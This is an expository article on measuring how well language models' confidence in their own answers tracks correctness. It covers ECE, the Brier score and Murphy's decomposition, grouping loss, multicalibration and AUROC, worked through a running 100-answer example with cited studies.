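# Calibration versus discrimination in language models' predictions of their own correctness

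## Calibrated confidence that does not tell right answers from wrong ones

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its answers to questions about medicine, law, programming and other subjects are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong, so researchers have tried to obtain from the model an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely each answer is to be correct. They usually test these estimates for calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers among all answers with that confidence. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

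Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A user with time to check only 30 answers would have to pick them at random, and could expect to catch 9 of the 30 errors. A predictor that gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall success rate is called a base-rate predictor. It needs only a record of past results, not the questions.

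### Self-predictions and how researchers obtain them

A self-prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer to a question is correct. The most direct way to get one is to ask the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that gives the model a multiple-choice question and the model's earlier answer, then asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Other prompts ask for a whole number from 0 to 100. This "verbalized" confidence requires no access to the model's internals, but it depends heavily on the form of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three forms on five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels, and a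 decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They decided in advance that treating the three as one quantity would require a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 stated a confidence of 90 or more, and in 26.8% of those cases the same model declined to answer when the other prompt allowed it to. Under that scoring, answering has a positive expected value whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so declining is inconsistent with a stated confidence of 90. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent. Still, anyone who reports a model's confidence ought to report the prompt as well.

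Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every possible token, so when a question has lettered options, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated in this format, though replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. This method is harder to apply to free-form answers, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

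For such answers, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure they called P(True). They sampled an answer from the model, showed it the question and the answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". These probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and they improved when examples were added. The prompt doesn't mark the answer as the model's own, which matters for claims about self-knowledge because the procedure is the same as for judging someone else's answer.

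A trained predictor doesn't need to see a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues attached an extra output to the model and trained it on questions alone to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pushes the output towards two thirds. They acknowledge that a predictor trained this way might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what this particular model can answer.

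*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common methods for estimating a model's confidence into five families. Some of these methods sample several answers to the same question and use how much the answers agree as the confidence. What the score estimates also depends on when the model produces it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence before reasoning, which can only reflect the chance that the model will solve the question, from confidence after answering, which can reflect whether the answer it gave is right. In the example of the 100 questions, each confidence score is for the one answer the model gave to that question.

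These measurements require a person or program to mark each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Kadavath and colleagues marked trivia answers by comparing text, while work on mathematics generally uses an automatic verifier to compare the final answer with a reference. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic marks and found agreement on 195. In all five disagreements, the program had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. Such errors directly affect the calibration figure. If a grader wrongly fails 5 of the 70 correct answers in the example, the model's recorded success rate drops to 65%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by five percentage points.

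### Calibration defined and measured

A model's confidence is calibrated if, for every value c that it gives,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration applies to all the answers that share a confidence value, taken together. It doesn't restrict how many values there are or which answers receive each one. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a classifier that always outputs the overall probability of the outcome is perfectly calibrated.

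The standard summary of departures from this condition is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins B₁, …, B_M by their confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the success rate and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the share of answers it holds:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, acc(Bₘ) is the share of correct answers in bin m, and conf(Bₘ) is the mean confidence in that bin. For the base-rate predictor, all 100 answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is (100/100) · |0.70 − 0.70| = 0.

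A two-level predictor with the same 70 right answers gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 25 of those are right. Its ECE is (50/100) · |0.90 − 0.90| + (50/100) · |0.50 − 0.50|, which is again 0. The user with time for 30 checks would now use them all on answers marked 0.5 and could expect to catch 15 errors instead of 9. ECE does not reflect this improvement because it was already 0.

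Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Finlay and colleagues both warn, when they introduce ECE, that calibrated confidence may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Both report further measures for that reason. Xia and colleagues simulated the case with 100,000 questions of evenly spread difficulty and ten answers to each. A predictor that always gave 0.5, the average success rate, had an ECE of 0.00. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, was 0.50, the same as chance.

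Confidence scores from real models can also come close to the base-rate predictor. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, about 28% of which the models had answered correctly. Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE (0.037), ahead of a predictor trained on the model's internal states (0.050) and agreement among ten sampled answers (0.070). Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated verbal confidence never rose above 0.50. Recalibration can easily have this effect, because when a raw signal carries little information about correctness, the best-fitting correction pulls every value towards the average success rate.

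Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the bins. Ghosh and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width for the figures above; with 10, the ECE of the predictor trained on internal states falls from 0.050 to 0.034. Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with an equal number of predictions in each, so their figures are not directly comparable with either. Wide bins can hide errors entirely. Suppose a model gives 0.64 to 50 of the 100 answers, of which 38 are right, and 0.76 to the other 50, of which 32 are right, so that it is more confident where it does worse. With five bins of equal width, both values fall between 0.6 and 0.8, mean confidence and success rate are both 0.70, and the ECE is 0. With ten, the two values fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.12.

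Small samples also add noise. In 95% of 100-question tests, a model with a true success rate of 0.70 will answer about 61 to 79 questions correctly. The running example uses its counts as exact rates, without accounting for this noise.

### Calibration belongs to a population of questions

The probability in the definition of calibration is a probability over some population of questions, and a model calibrated on one population need not be calibrated on another. The base-rate predictor shows this most plainly. Suppose that the 100 questions consist of 50 easy ones, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right half the time, and that the two-level predictor's 0.9 and 0.5 follow this division. Change the mix, and leave both predictors as they are:

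| Easy / hard questions | Expected right answers | ECE, base-rate predictor | ECE, two-level predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 82 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 20 / 80 | 58 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0 / 100 | 50 | 0.20 | 0 |

The base-rate predictor still gives 0.70, so it is off by the change in the success rate. Resetting it to the new rate requires grading a new batch of answers.

A model trained to report accurate confidence can also adjust it too little when problems get harder. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward for accurate confidence and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, Math500 and the harder MinervaMath. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A calibrated model's mean confidence equals its success rate, so this model cannot have been calibrated on both sets.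 Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor erred in the opposite direction. It was trained on trivia questions and was very well calibrated on new ones, but its estimates were uniformly too low on Lambada, a task of supplying the last word of a passage.

The two-level predictor stays calibrated in every row of the table only because the table keeps the success rate within each level fixed. That assumption can also fail. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a separate predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Among computer security answers to which it gave between 70% and 80% confidence, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so it looked well calibrated. They then split these answers by the reasoning the model had written before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning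 considered several plausible answers and 90.6% elsewhere, but mean confidence was about 76% in both groups. The same predictor would therefore be overconfident by about 25 points on a set of questions that mostly led the model to consider several plausible answers.

A natural remedy is to require more than calibration on average. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) proposes calibration within groups of question-and-answer pairs, and Fedorova and colleagues use multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each of a chosen set of groups that may overlap. The base-rate predictor fails this requirement if easy and hard questions are treated as separate groups. How much the requirement helps depends on how the groups are chosen and how fine they are. Fedorova and colleagues note that if every instance is its own group, exact calibration in every group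 forces the predictor to output the true probability for each instance. Most reports of a "well-calibrated" model refer to the opposite extreme, calibration over the whole population as a single group.

### Knowing, and knowing that one knows

Kadavath and colleagues write that a model "must know something about what it knows" if it can give calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" The base-rate predictor gives calibrated answers by answering 70% to every such question. At most, it knows what share of the questions it can answer, but not which ones.

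Philosophers distinguish first-order knowledge, which is about the world, from second-order knowledge, which is about one's own knowledge. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has second-order knowledge if they also know that they know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the simple form of the KK principle is that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. A weaker form holds only that they are in a position to know it. Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962, for a demanding concept of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. Reliabilists, who hold roughly that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, tend to reject it, because a person can have a reliable memory without knowing that it is reliable. On this sort of view, according to *The KK Principle*, knowing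 that one knows something involves knowing that one believes it and that the belief comes from a reliable process.

The KK principle is about whether first-order knowledge brings second-order knowledge with it. It leaves open what second-order knowledge would require of a thinker whose opinions about its own answers are probabilities. Calibration might be enough, in which case the base-rate predictor qualifies. Another candidate is resolution, the extent to which success rates differ from the overall rate when answers are grouped by confidence. The two-level predictor has some resolution, and the base-rate predictor has none. A stricter requirement would be that confidence separate individual right answers from individual wrong ones. Even the two-level predictor fails to meet it, because five of the 50 answers to which it gives 0.9 are wrong, and they get the same confidence as the 45 right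 ones.

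## Resolution and the Murphy decomposition of the Brier score

The base-rate predictor and the two-level predictor both have an ECE of 0, although only the two-level predictor helps a user find errors. The Brier score separates them. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging forecasts of events such as rain. For self-predictions, let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. With n answers, the score is

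B = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A predictor that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of which answers are right, and a predictor scores 0 only if it gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. The base-rate predictor is off by 0.3 on the 70 right answers and by 0.7 on the 30 wrong ones, so it scores (70 · 0.09 + 30 · 0.49)/100 = 0.21. The two-level predictor scores (45 · 0.01 + 5 · 0.81 + 50 · 0.25)/100 = 0.17.

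Published values follow two conventions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so its scores run from 0 to 2. When the only outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", this doubles each value given here.

### Murphy's three terms

Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition of the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It applies to a predictor that uses a limited number of confidence values, and it groups the answers by confidence. Group k holds nₖ answers, all with confidence cₖ, and a share aₖ of them is correct. The overall success rate is ā, which is 0.70 in the example.

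Since y² = y when y is 0 or 1, the mean squared error within group k is

cₖ² − 2cₖaₖ + aₖ = (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ)

Averaging over the groups, with each weighted by its share of the answers, gives

B = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum is the calibration term. Like ECE, it depends on the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, but it squares the gap. The second sum, called refinement, is the score the predictor would get if it kept its groups and were perfectly calibrated. Lower refinement is better, despite the name. Frederick Sanders published this two-part version in 1963, and Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg later used it to compare forecasters.

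Murphy's version splits refinement again. The quantity aₖ(1 − aₖ) is 0 when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them are right. Its weighted average is ā − Σₖ (nₖ/n)aₖ². The average of the squared success rates equals the square of their average plus their variance, so

Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ) = ā(1 − ā) − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − ā)²

Substituting this into the two-part version gives

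B = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

or, in words, Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are right. If 70 out of 100 are right, it is 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21, which is also the score of the base-rate predictor. Resolution is the variance of the groups' success rates. It is 0 when every group has the same success rate, and it reaches its maximum, the uncertainty, when every group is entirely right or entirely wrong. A predictor with full resolution and perfect calibration therefore scores 0.

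Siegert gives a more intuitive reading in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*. Recalibrating a predictor means replacing each of its confidence values with the success rate of its group. Murphy's calibration term is the amount by which this improves the Brier score, and resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated predictor then beats the base-rate predictor. Resolution therefore measures how useful the confidence values would be to someone who already knew the success rate for each value.

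Merkle and Hartman use "discrimination" for Murphy's resolution term. Resolution is related to discrimination in the sense of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but a predictor can have full resolution and still rank every incorrect answer above every correct one.

### Five predictors compared

The table applies the decomposition to five predictors for the same 100 answers. Uncertainty is 0.21 in every row.

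| Predictor | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate: 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Two-level: 0.9 (45 of 50 right), 0.5 (25 of 50 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Underconfident two-level: same groups, but 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Compressed: 1.00 if right, 0.99 if wrong | 0.294 | 0.21 | 0.294 |
| Reversed: 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 1 | 0.21 | 1 |

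The two-level predictor's success rates are each 0.2 away from the average, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, which is exactly its advantage over the base-rate predictor. The underconfident version understates every success rate by 20 points, which cancels this advantage and makes its Brier score equal to the base-rate predictor's. Recalibration would lower its score to 0.17, but no constant prediction can score below 0.21. Reporting only the Brier score, without its terms, hides this difference. Merkle and Hartman point out that if two forecasters have the same average score, neither can be better on both calibration and resolution.

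The compressed predictor separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving every right answer a confidence of 1.00 and each of the 30 errors 0.99. Yet it scores 0.294, clearly worse than a predictor that can't distinguish between answers, because 0.99 is far too high a probability for answers that are all wrong. Each error adds 0.99² ≈ 0.98 before averaging, and the right answers add nothing. Recalibration changes the 1.00s to 1 and the 0.99s to 0, which lowers the score to 0.

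With the reversed predictor, one group is again entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so resolution is still at its maximum of 0.21. Resolution depends on the squared distance between each group's success rate and the average, regardless of which group has the higher confidence. The penalty for reversing the order falls entirely on the calibration term, which is 1. This makes resolution a reasonable measure of information, since a user who knows the order is reversed can still tell which answers are right, but a poor measure of what a user gets from taking the confidence at face value.

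Comparing Brier scores across models requires care, because the uncertainty term changes with accuracy. Mark Webster's *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations* gives the example of two perfectly calibrated predictions, one that a fair coin will land heads and one that it will land heads twice in a row. The expected scores are 0.25 and about 0.19, although both predictors have all the available information. Similarly, if a stronger language model answered 95 of the 100 questions correctly, a constant confidence of 0.95 would score 0.0475, far better than the two-level predictor's 0.17. Yet the stronger model's confidence would have no resolution.

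### Why a proper scoring rule rewards resolution

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, define it, a rule is proper if a forecaster who thinks an event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting x is

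q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when x = q. Even an honest report leaves a penalty of q(1 − q), and this remainder is what rewards resolution. Its graph against q is an arch, so the average of two points on it lies below the arch itself. A predictor that treats all 100 questions alike pays 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 on each. One that can divide them into halves with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5 pays 0.09 on one half and 0.25 on the other, an average of 0.17. Dividing a group into parts with different success rates always lowers the honest penalty.

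ECE has no such remainder, so a model that could report 0.9 and 0.5 gets no better an ECE for doing so than for always reporting the less informative 0.7. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* notes that maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap instead of the average, has the same problem.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every proper score, not just the Brier score, splits into uncertainty, calibration and resolution, and that a forecast that is better informed, in a precise statistical sense, has a better resolution term. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averages 0.61 for the base-rate predictor, 0.51 for the two-level predictor and 1.38 for the compressed one, the same order as under the Brier score. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart,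 2023) argues that calibration is no test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. It recommends the Brier score because the refinement part of that score measures how well the forecaster sorts the cases.

A predictor that sorts correct from incorrect answers perfectly can still do worse than one that doesn't sort them at all when a user has to act on its confidence values. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, considers a system that either acts on an answer or sends it to a person for review. If a wrong action costs C, a review costs R, and confidence is calibrated, the cheapest rule is to act whenever confidence exceeds 1 − R/C. Suppose a review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 5, so the threshold is 0.8. With the base-rate predictor, the system sends all 100 answers for review, at a cost of 100. With the two-level predictor,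 it acts on the 50 answers at 0.9, of which five are wrong, and reviews the rest, at a cost of 25 + 50 = 75. With the compressed predictor, it acts on everything, including 30 wrong answers, at a cost of 150. If the compressed predictor were recalibrated, the system would review only the 30 wrong answers, at a cost of 30.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the result that the Brier score equals the average, over all thresholds between 0 and 1, of the suitably scaled loss to a user with that threshold. Below 0.7, users of the base-rate and compressed predictors accept every answer and lose the same amount. Between 0.7 and 0.99, the compressed predictor does worse. It does better only above 0.99, where it makes no mistakes, but very few users have thresholds that high.

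### Estimating the terms

In a real test, sampling noise pushes the estimated calibration and resolution terms upwards, because both formulas square differences, so chance deviations in observed success rates add to the total in either direction. If the two-level predictor were tested many times, each time on 50 new answers per level, the calibration term would average 0.0034 instead of 0, and resolution would average 0.0417 instead of 0.04. These errors are small, but they grow as the groups shrink. A predictor that attached a different random number to each of the 100 answers would have 100 groups of one. Every group would be entirely right or entirely wrong, so measured resolution would be 0.21, the maximum, even though the confidence values contain no information.

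Noise also inflates ECE, and it does so more for the better predictor. In the same repeated test, ECE would average about 0.045 for the two-level predictor and 0.033 for the base-rate predictor, whose single group is larger. ECE can therefore slightly favour the less informative predictor on a finite test.

The usual remedy is to put nearby confidence values into bins, but this introduces other errors. In the earlier example, the model is correct more often at a confidence of 0.64 than at 0.76. Its true calibration term is 0.0144, its resolution is 0.0036 and its Brier score is 0.2208. If both values fall into one bin, the calibration term and the resolution both come out as 0, and the terms add up to 0.21 instead of 0.2208. Siegert explains that this happens because putting bin averages into the formula decomposes the score of a different set of forecasts, in which each confidence is replaced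 by the average of its bin. He suggests computing the terms as differences between Brier scores instead. Terms computed this way always add up, but the method still requires choosing how to recalibrate.

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid the choice of bins by fitting the success rate as a function of confidence that never decreases. Where observed success rates fall as confidence rises, the procedure merges those confidence values into one group. The reversed predictor's two values therefore merge, every prediction becomes 0.7, and the resolution-like term falls from 0.21 to 0, while the compressed predictor keeps its 0.21. They illustrate the method with competing day-ahead forecasts of solar flares, for which uncertainty is 0.211, almost the same as in the running example. Of the four forecasts they compare in detail, the best, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration,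 had a Brier score of 0.144, and the worst had 0.193. For comparison, the gap between the base-rate and two-level predictors is 0.04.

### Differences inside a confidence group

Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence groups. It doesn't measure variation within a group, which may be large. Suppose that the model always gets 40 of the 50 questions to which the two-level predictor gives 0.9 right, and gets each of the other 10 right half the time. The expected number of right answers is 40 + 5 = 45, so 0.9 is perfectly calibrated for the group, even though each question in it has a success rate of either 1 or 0.5.

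Meelis Kull and Peter Flach gave the resulting error the name grouping loss in 2015. It is the error that remains when cases with different true success rates receive the same confidence. For the Brier score, it is the average variance of the true success rates among cases that share a confidence value. In the group at 0.9, this is

(40/50)(1.0 − 0.9)² + (10/50)(0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04

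Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a general version of the decomposition in which this loss has its own term. Let S be the confidence, C the success rate among all cases with that confidence, and Q the true success rate given everything known about the case. Then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

where Y is correctness and E stands for the average over cases. The terms are the calibration term, the grouping loss and an irreducible remainder, so the last two together make up refinement. If the 50 questions at 0.5 really are all alike, the two-level predictor's calibration term is 0, its grouping loss over all 100 questions is 0.02 and its remainder is 0.15, which again makes 0.17. A predictor that gave 1.0 to the 40 safe questions and 0.5 to the other 60 would score 0.15, and its resolution would be 0.06 instead of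 0.04. Grouping loss is resolution that the predictor could have had and doesn't.

How much resolution the two-level predictor could have had depends on what counts as known about a case. If only the question is known, Q is the share of right answers the model would give if it answered the question repeatedly. If the model's actual answer is also known, then for a factual question Q is 1 or 0, so the irreducible remainder disappears and the predictor's whole 0.17 is grouping loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado more generally describe the "irreducible" part as relative to the information available. Anyone reporting a grouping loss should therefore state what information it assumes.

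Recalibration that uses only the confidence value can't remove grouping loss, because any function applied to 0.9 gives all 50 questions the same new number. Brom's audit includes a commercial system, Jev, that creates large groups like this just by rounding its probabilities to two decimal places. On 1,000 test items in Portuguese, Jev gave exactly 1.00 to 728 answers, four of which were wrong. Recalibrating the 1.00 can't separate those four from the 724 correct answers.

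Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because nobody observes Q directly. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) proposed an estimator and found grouping loss in modern neural networks for images and text, notably when the test data differed from the training data. The method divides cases with the same confidence into subgroups and measures how much success rates vary between subgroups. The result is a lower bound because it omits differences within subgroups.

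Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They used a knowledge base to generate close to 30,000 questions about people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of music. They put the questions to small LLaMA and Mistral models, and obtained confidence either by asking the model for it or by checking whether several sampled answers agreed. With the agreement method, Mistral-7B's confidence in birth years looked close to calibrated overall. But when they divided the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

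For those birth-year answers, Chen and colleagues report an average calibration loss of 0.013 and an estimated grouping loss of 0.002. The calibration loss was at least four times as large as the estimated grouping loss in all twelve combinations of model, method and question type. (Several of their Brier scores exceed 1, so they evidently use the scale from 0 to 2.) Grouping loss was the smaller problem for these models by this estimate, but the estimate is a lower bound, and an average over all answers can hide a large loss in a minority of them. Chen and colleagues then calibrated each subgroup separately, which lowered both the Brier score and the grouping loss. This is consistent with the limit on recalibration, because their correction uses facts about the question as well as the confidence value.

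### Multicalibration as a partial remedy

Multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration within each of several chosen groups, can reduce grouping loss. Brom uses a form that requires average correctness to be within a small tolerance κ of average confidence for every combination of a group and a confidence bin that holds enough answers. If the 10 uncertain questions from the example are one of the groups, the two-level predictor fails by a wide margin, because their success rate is 0.5 and their confidence is 0.9. To pass, it must give them a different confidence from the 40 safe questions, which removes the grouping loss.

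Other choices of groups can hide the difference entirely. Suppose the groups are five school subjects, and the 50 questions at 0.9 include eight safe questions and two uncertain ones from each subject. The success rate at 0.9 is then 90% in every subject, so the predictor passes even though its grouping loss within that confidence group is still 0.04. Even the base-rate predictor passes if the model has a 70% success rate in every subject. Finer groups can reveal more of these differences, but they require more data. Twenty groups and ten bins make 200 combinations, and with 50 graded answers in each, the success rate in a combination would typically still be uncertain by several points either way.

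Brom's audit covers typed decision models, which read a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. They are related to language models but do not generate text, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy. One of them, the 322-million-parameter multilingual version of the open model Laya, had to choose the purpose of each of 1,000 Portuguese requests from five options. It got 73% right without further training on the task. Its ECE was 0.110 as delivered and 0.045 after temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's scores by one fitted constant. In the scenario about dates and times, ECE was still 0.312 after the correction.

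Brom attributes part of this gap to the upward bias of ECE in small groups. The audit includes any scenario with at least 30 items. A perfectly calibrated predictor with 30 answers, three in each of ten bins and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, would on average show an ECE of about 0.19 from noise alone. The median across Laya's scenarios was 0.142, so much of that could be noise. Laya's worst value, 0.312, is harder to explain this way, although the highest of several values is more likely to be inflated by noise. Jev, which was right on about 95% of the same requests, had an ECE of 0.020 overall and 0.077 in its worst scenario.

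Pooling benchmarks can hide miscalibration. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early evaluations of such systems, reports a test on detecting alignment failures in which ECE was 0.047 with all benchmarks pooled, while the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. The average probability did not follow the differences in base rate between benchmarks, so it was too high on some and too low on others, and pooling cancelled the errors. *TypedBench* (2026) found the same cancellation between questions within a single model, which can be overconfident on one question it applies to many cases and underconfident on another. It recommends fitting a separate correction for each question, since any single correction for the whole model would make some of them worse.

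## Discrimination: ranking right answers above wrong ones

Discrimination is the tendency to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Unlike resolution, it depends on the order of the confidence scores. The reversed predictor, for example, has full resolution even though it gives every wrong answer more confidence than any right one. Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC.

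### The ROC curve for a model's own answers

Suppose a user accepts every answer whose confidence is at least some threshold t. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) defines the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of incorrect answers that pass it:

TPR(t) = P(confidence ≥ t | correct)

FPR(t) = P(confidence ≥ t | incorrect)

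The ROC curve plots the share of right answers the user accepts against the share of wrong answers the user accepts, as the confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls. It runs from (0, 0), where the user accepts nothing, to (1, 1), where the user accepts everything. Suppose a predictor reports only two confidence levels, and a threshold of 0.9 accepts 45 of the 70 right answers and 5 of the 30 wrong ones. This adds a point at (0.17, 0.64). The area under the straight lines joining the three points is about 0.74.

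The area is also a probability. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(correct one has higher confidence) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

The 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 2,100 such pairs. With the two-level predictor, the right answer has the higher confidence in 45 · 25 = 1,125 of them, the two tie in 850, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 125. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, which again gives 0.74. Some papers score uncertainty instead of confidence. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that an incorrect answer gets the higher uncertainty, which is the same number.

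| Predictor | AUROC | Resolution, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 0.5 | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.74 | 19% |
| Underconfident two-level | 0.74 | 19% |
| Compressed | 1.0 | 100% |
| Reversed | 0 | 100% |

The two versions of the two-level predictor have the same AUROC because changing the confidence values without changing their order does not affect how any pair is ranked. For the same reason, AUROC does not detect the compressed predictor's overconfidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses the same example to distinguish discrimination from calibration.

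Confidence can carry information about correctness even when the AUROC is 0.5, though it usually doesn't. If a predictor gives 0.7 to every wrong answer, 0.9 to half of the right ones and 0.5 to the other half, a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one exactly half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. But resolution is at its maximum, and anyone who knew the pattern could identify every error by its confidence of 0.7.

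Two signals with the same AUROC can differ in ways that matter to a user. If a model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, one signal might mark 15 of the wrong answers "low" and everything else "high", while another marks 35 of the right answers "high" and everything else "low". Both have an AUROC of 0.75. The first is better for finding errors, since every answer it marks "low" is wrong, while the second is better for finding answers that need no check, since every answer it marks "high" is right. A user who has time to check 30 answers, and starts with those marked "low", could expect to catch about 18 errors with the first signal and 14 with the second.

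### The same AUROC at different success rates

AUROC compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, so unlike resolution, it does not depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a signal marks 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers as "high", and the rest as "low". Its AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80 whatever the model's accuracy. The table shows what the two labels mean for models of different accuracy, with 100 answers each.

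| Accuracy | Marked "high" (share right) | Marked "low" (share right) | AUROC | Resolution, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 (80%) | 50 (20%) | 0.80 | 36% |
| 70% | 62 (90%) | 38 (37%) | 0.80 | 32% |
| 95% | 77 (99%) | 23 (83%) | 0.80 | 10% |

At 50% accuracy, an answer marked "low" is probably wrong. At 95% accuracy, the signal marks 19 right answers and 4 wrong ones as "low" out of 100 answers, so an answer with that label is still about 83% likely to be right. A user would have to check all 23 to find four of the five errors.

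This can make a signal with a respectable AUROC useless for a particular decision. With the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 5 for a wrong action, it is worth acting on any answer that is more than 80% likely to be right. At 70% accuracy, acting on the "high" answers and reviewing the others costs 68 per 100 answers (30 for wrong actions and 38 for reviews), compared with 100 for reviewing everything. At 95% accuracy, answers in both groups are more than 80% likely to be right, so the system acts on all of them and the cost is 25, the same as without the signal.

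The table holds the rates fixed at 80% and 20%, but they can vary in real models. A more accurate model makes fewer obvious mistakes, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. On some tasks, errors instead become easier to spot as accuracy improves, because whatever helps a model answer also helps it judge the answer. Comparing AUROCs between models or tasks therefore requires some idea of how much discrimination to expect at a given level of ability.

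### Discrimination relative to task ability

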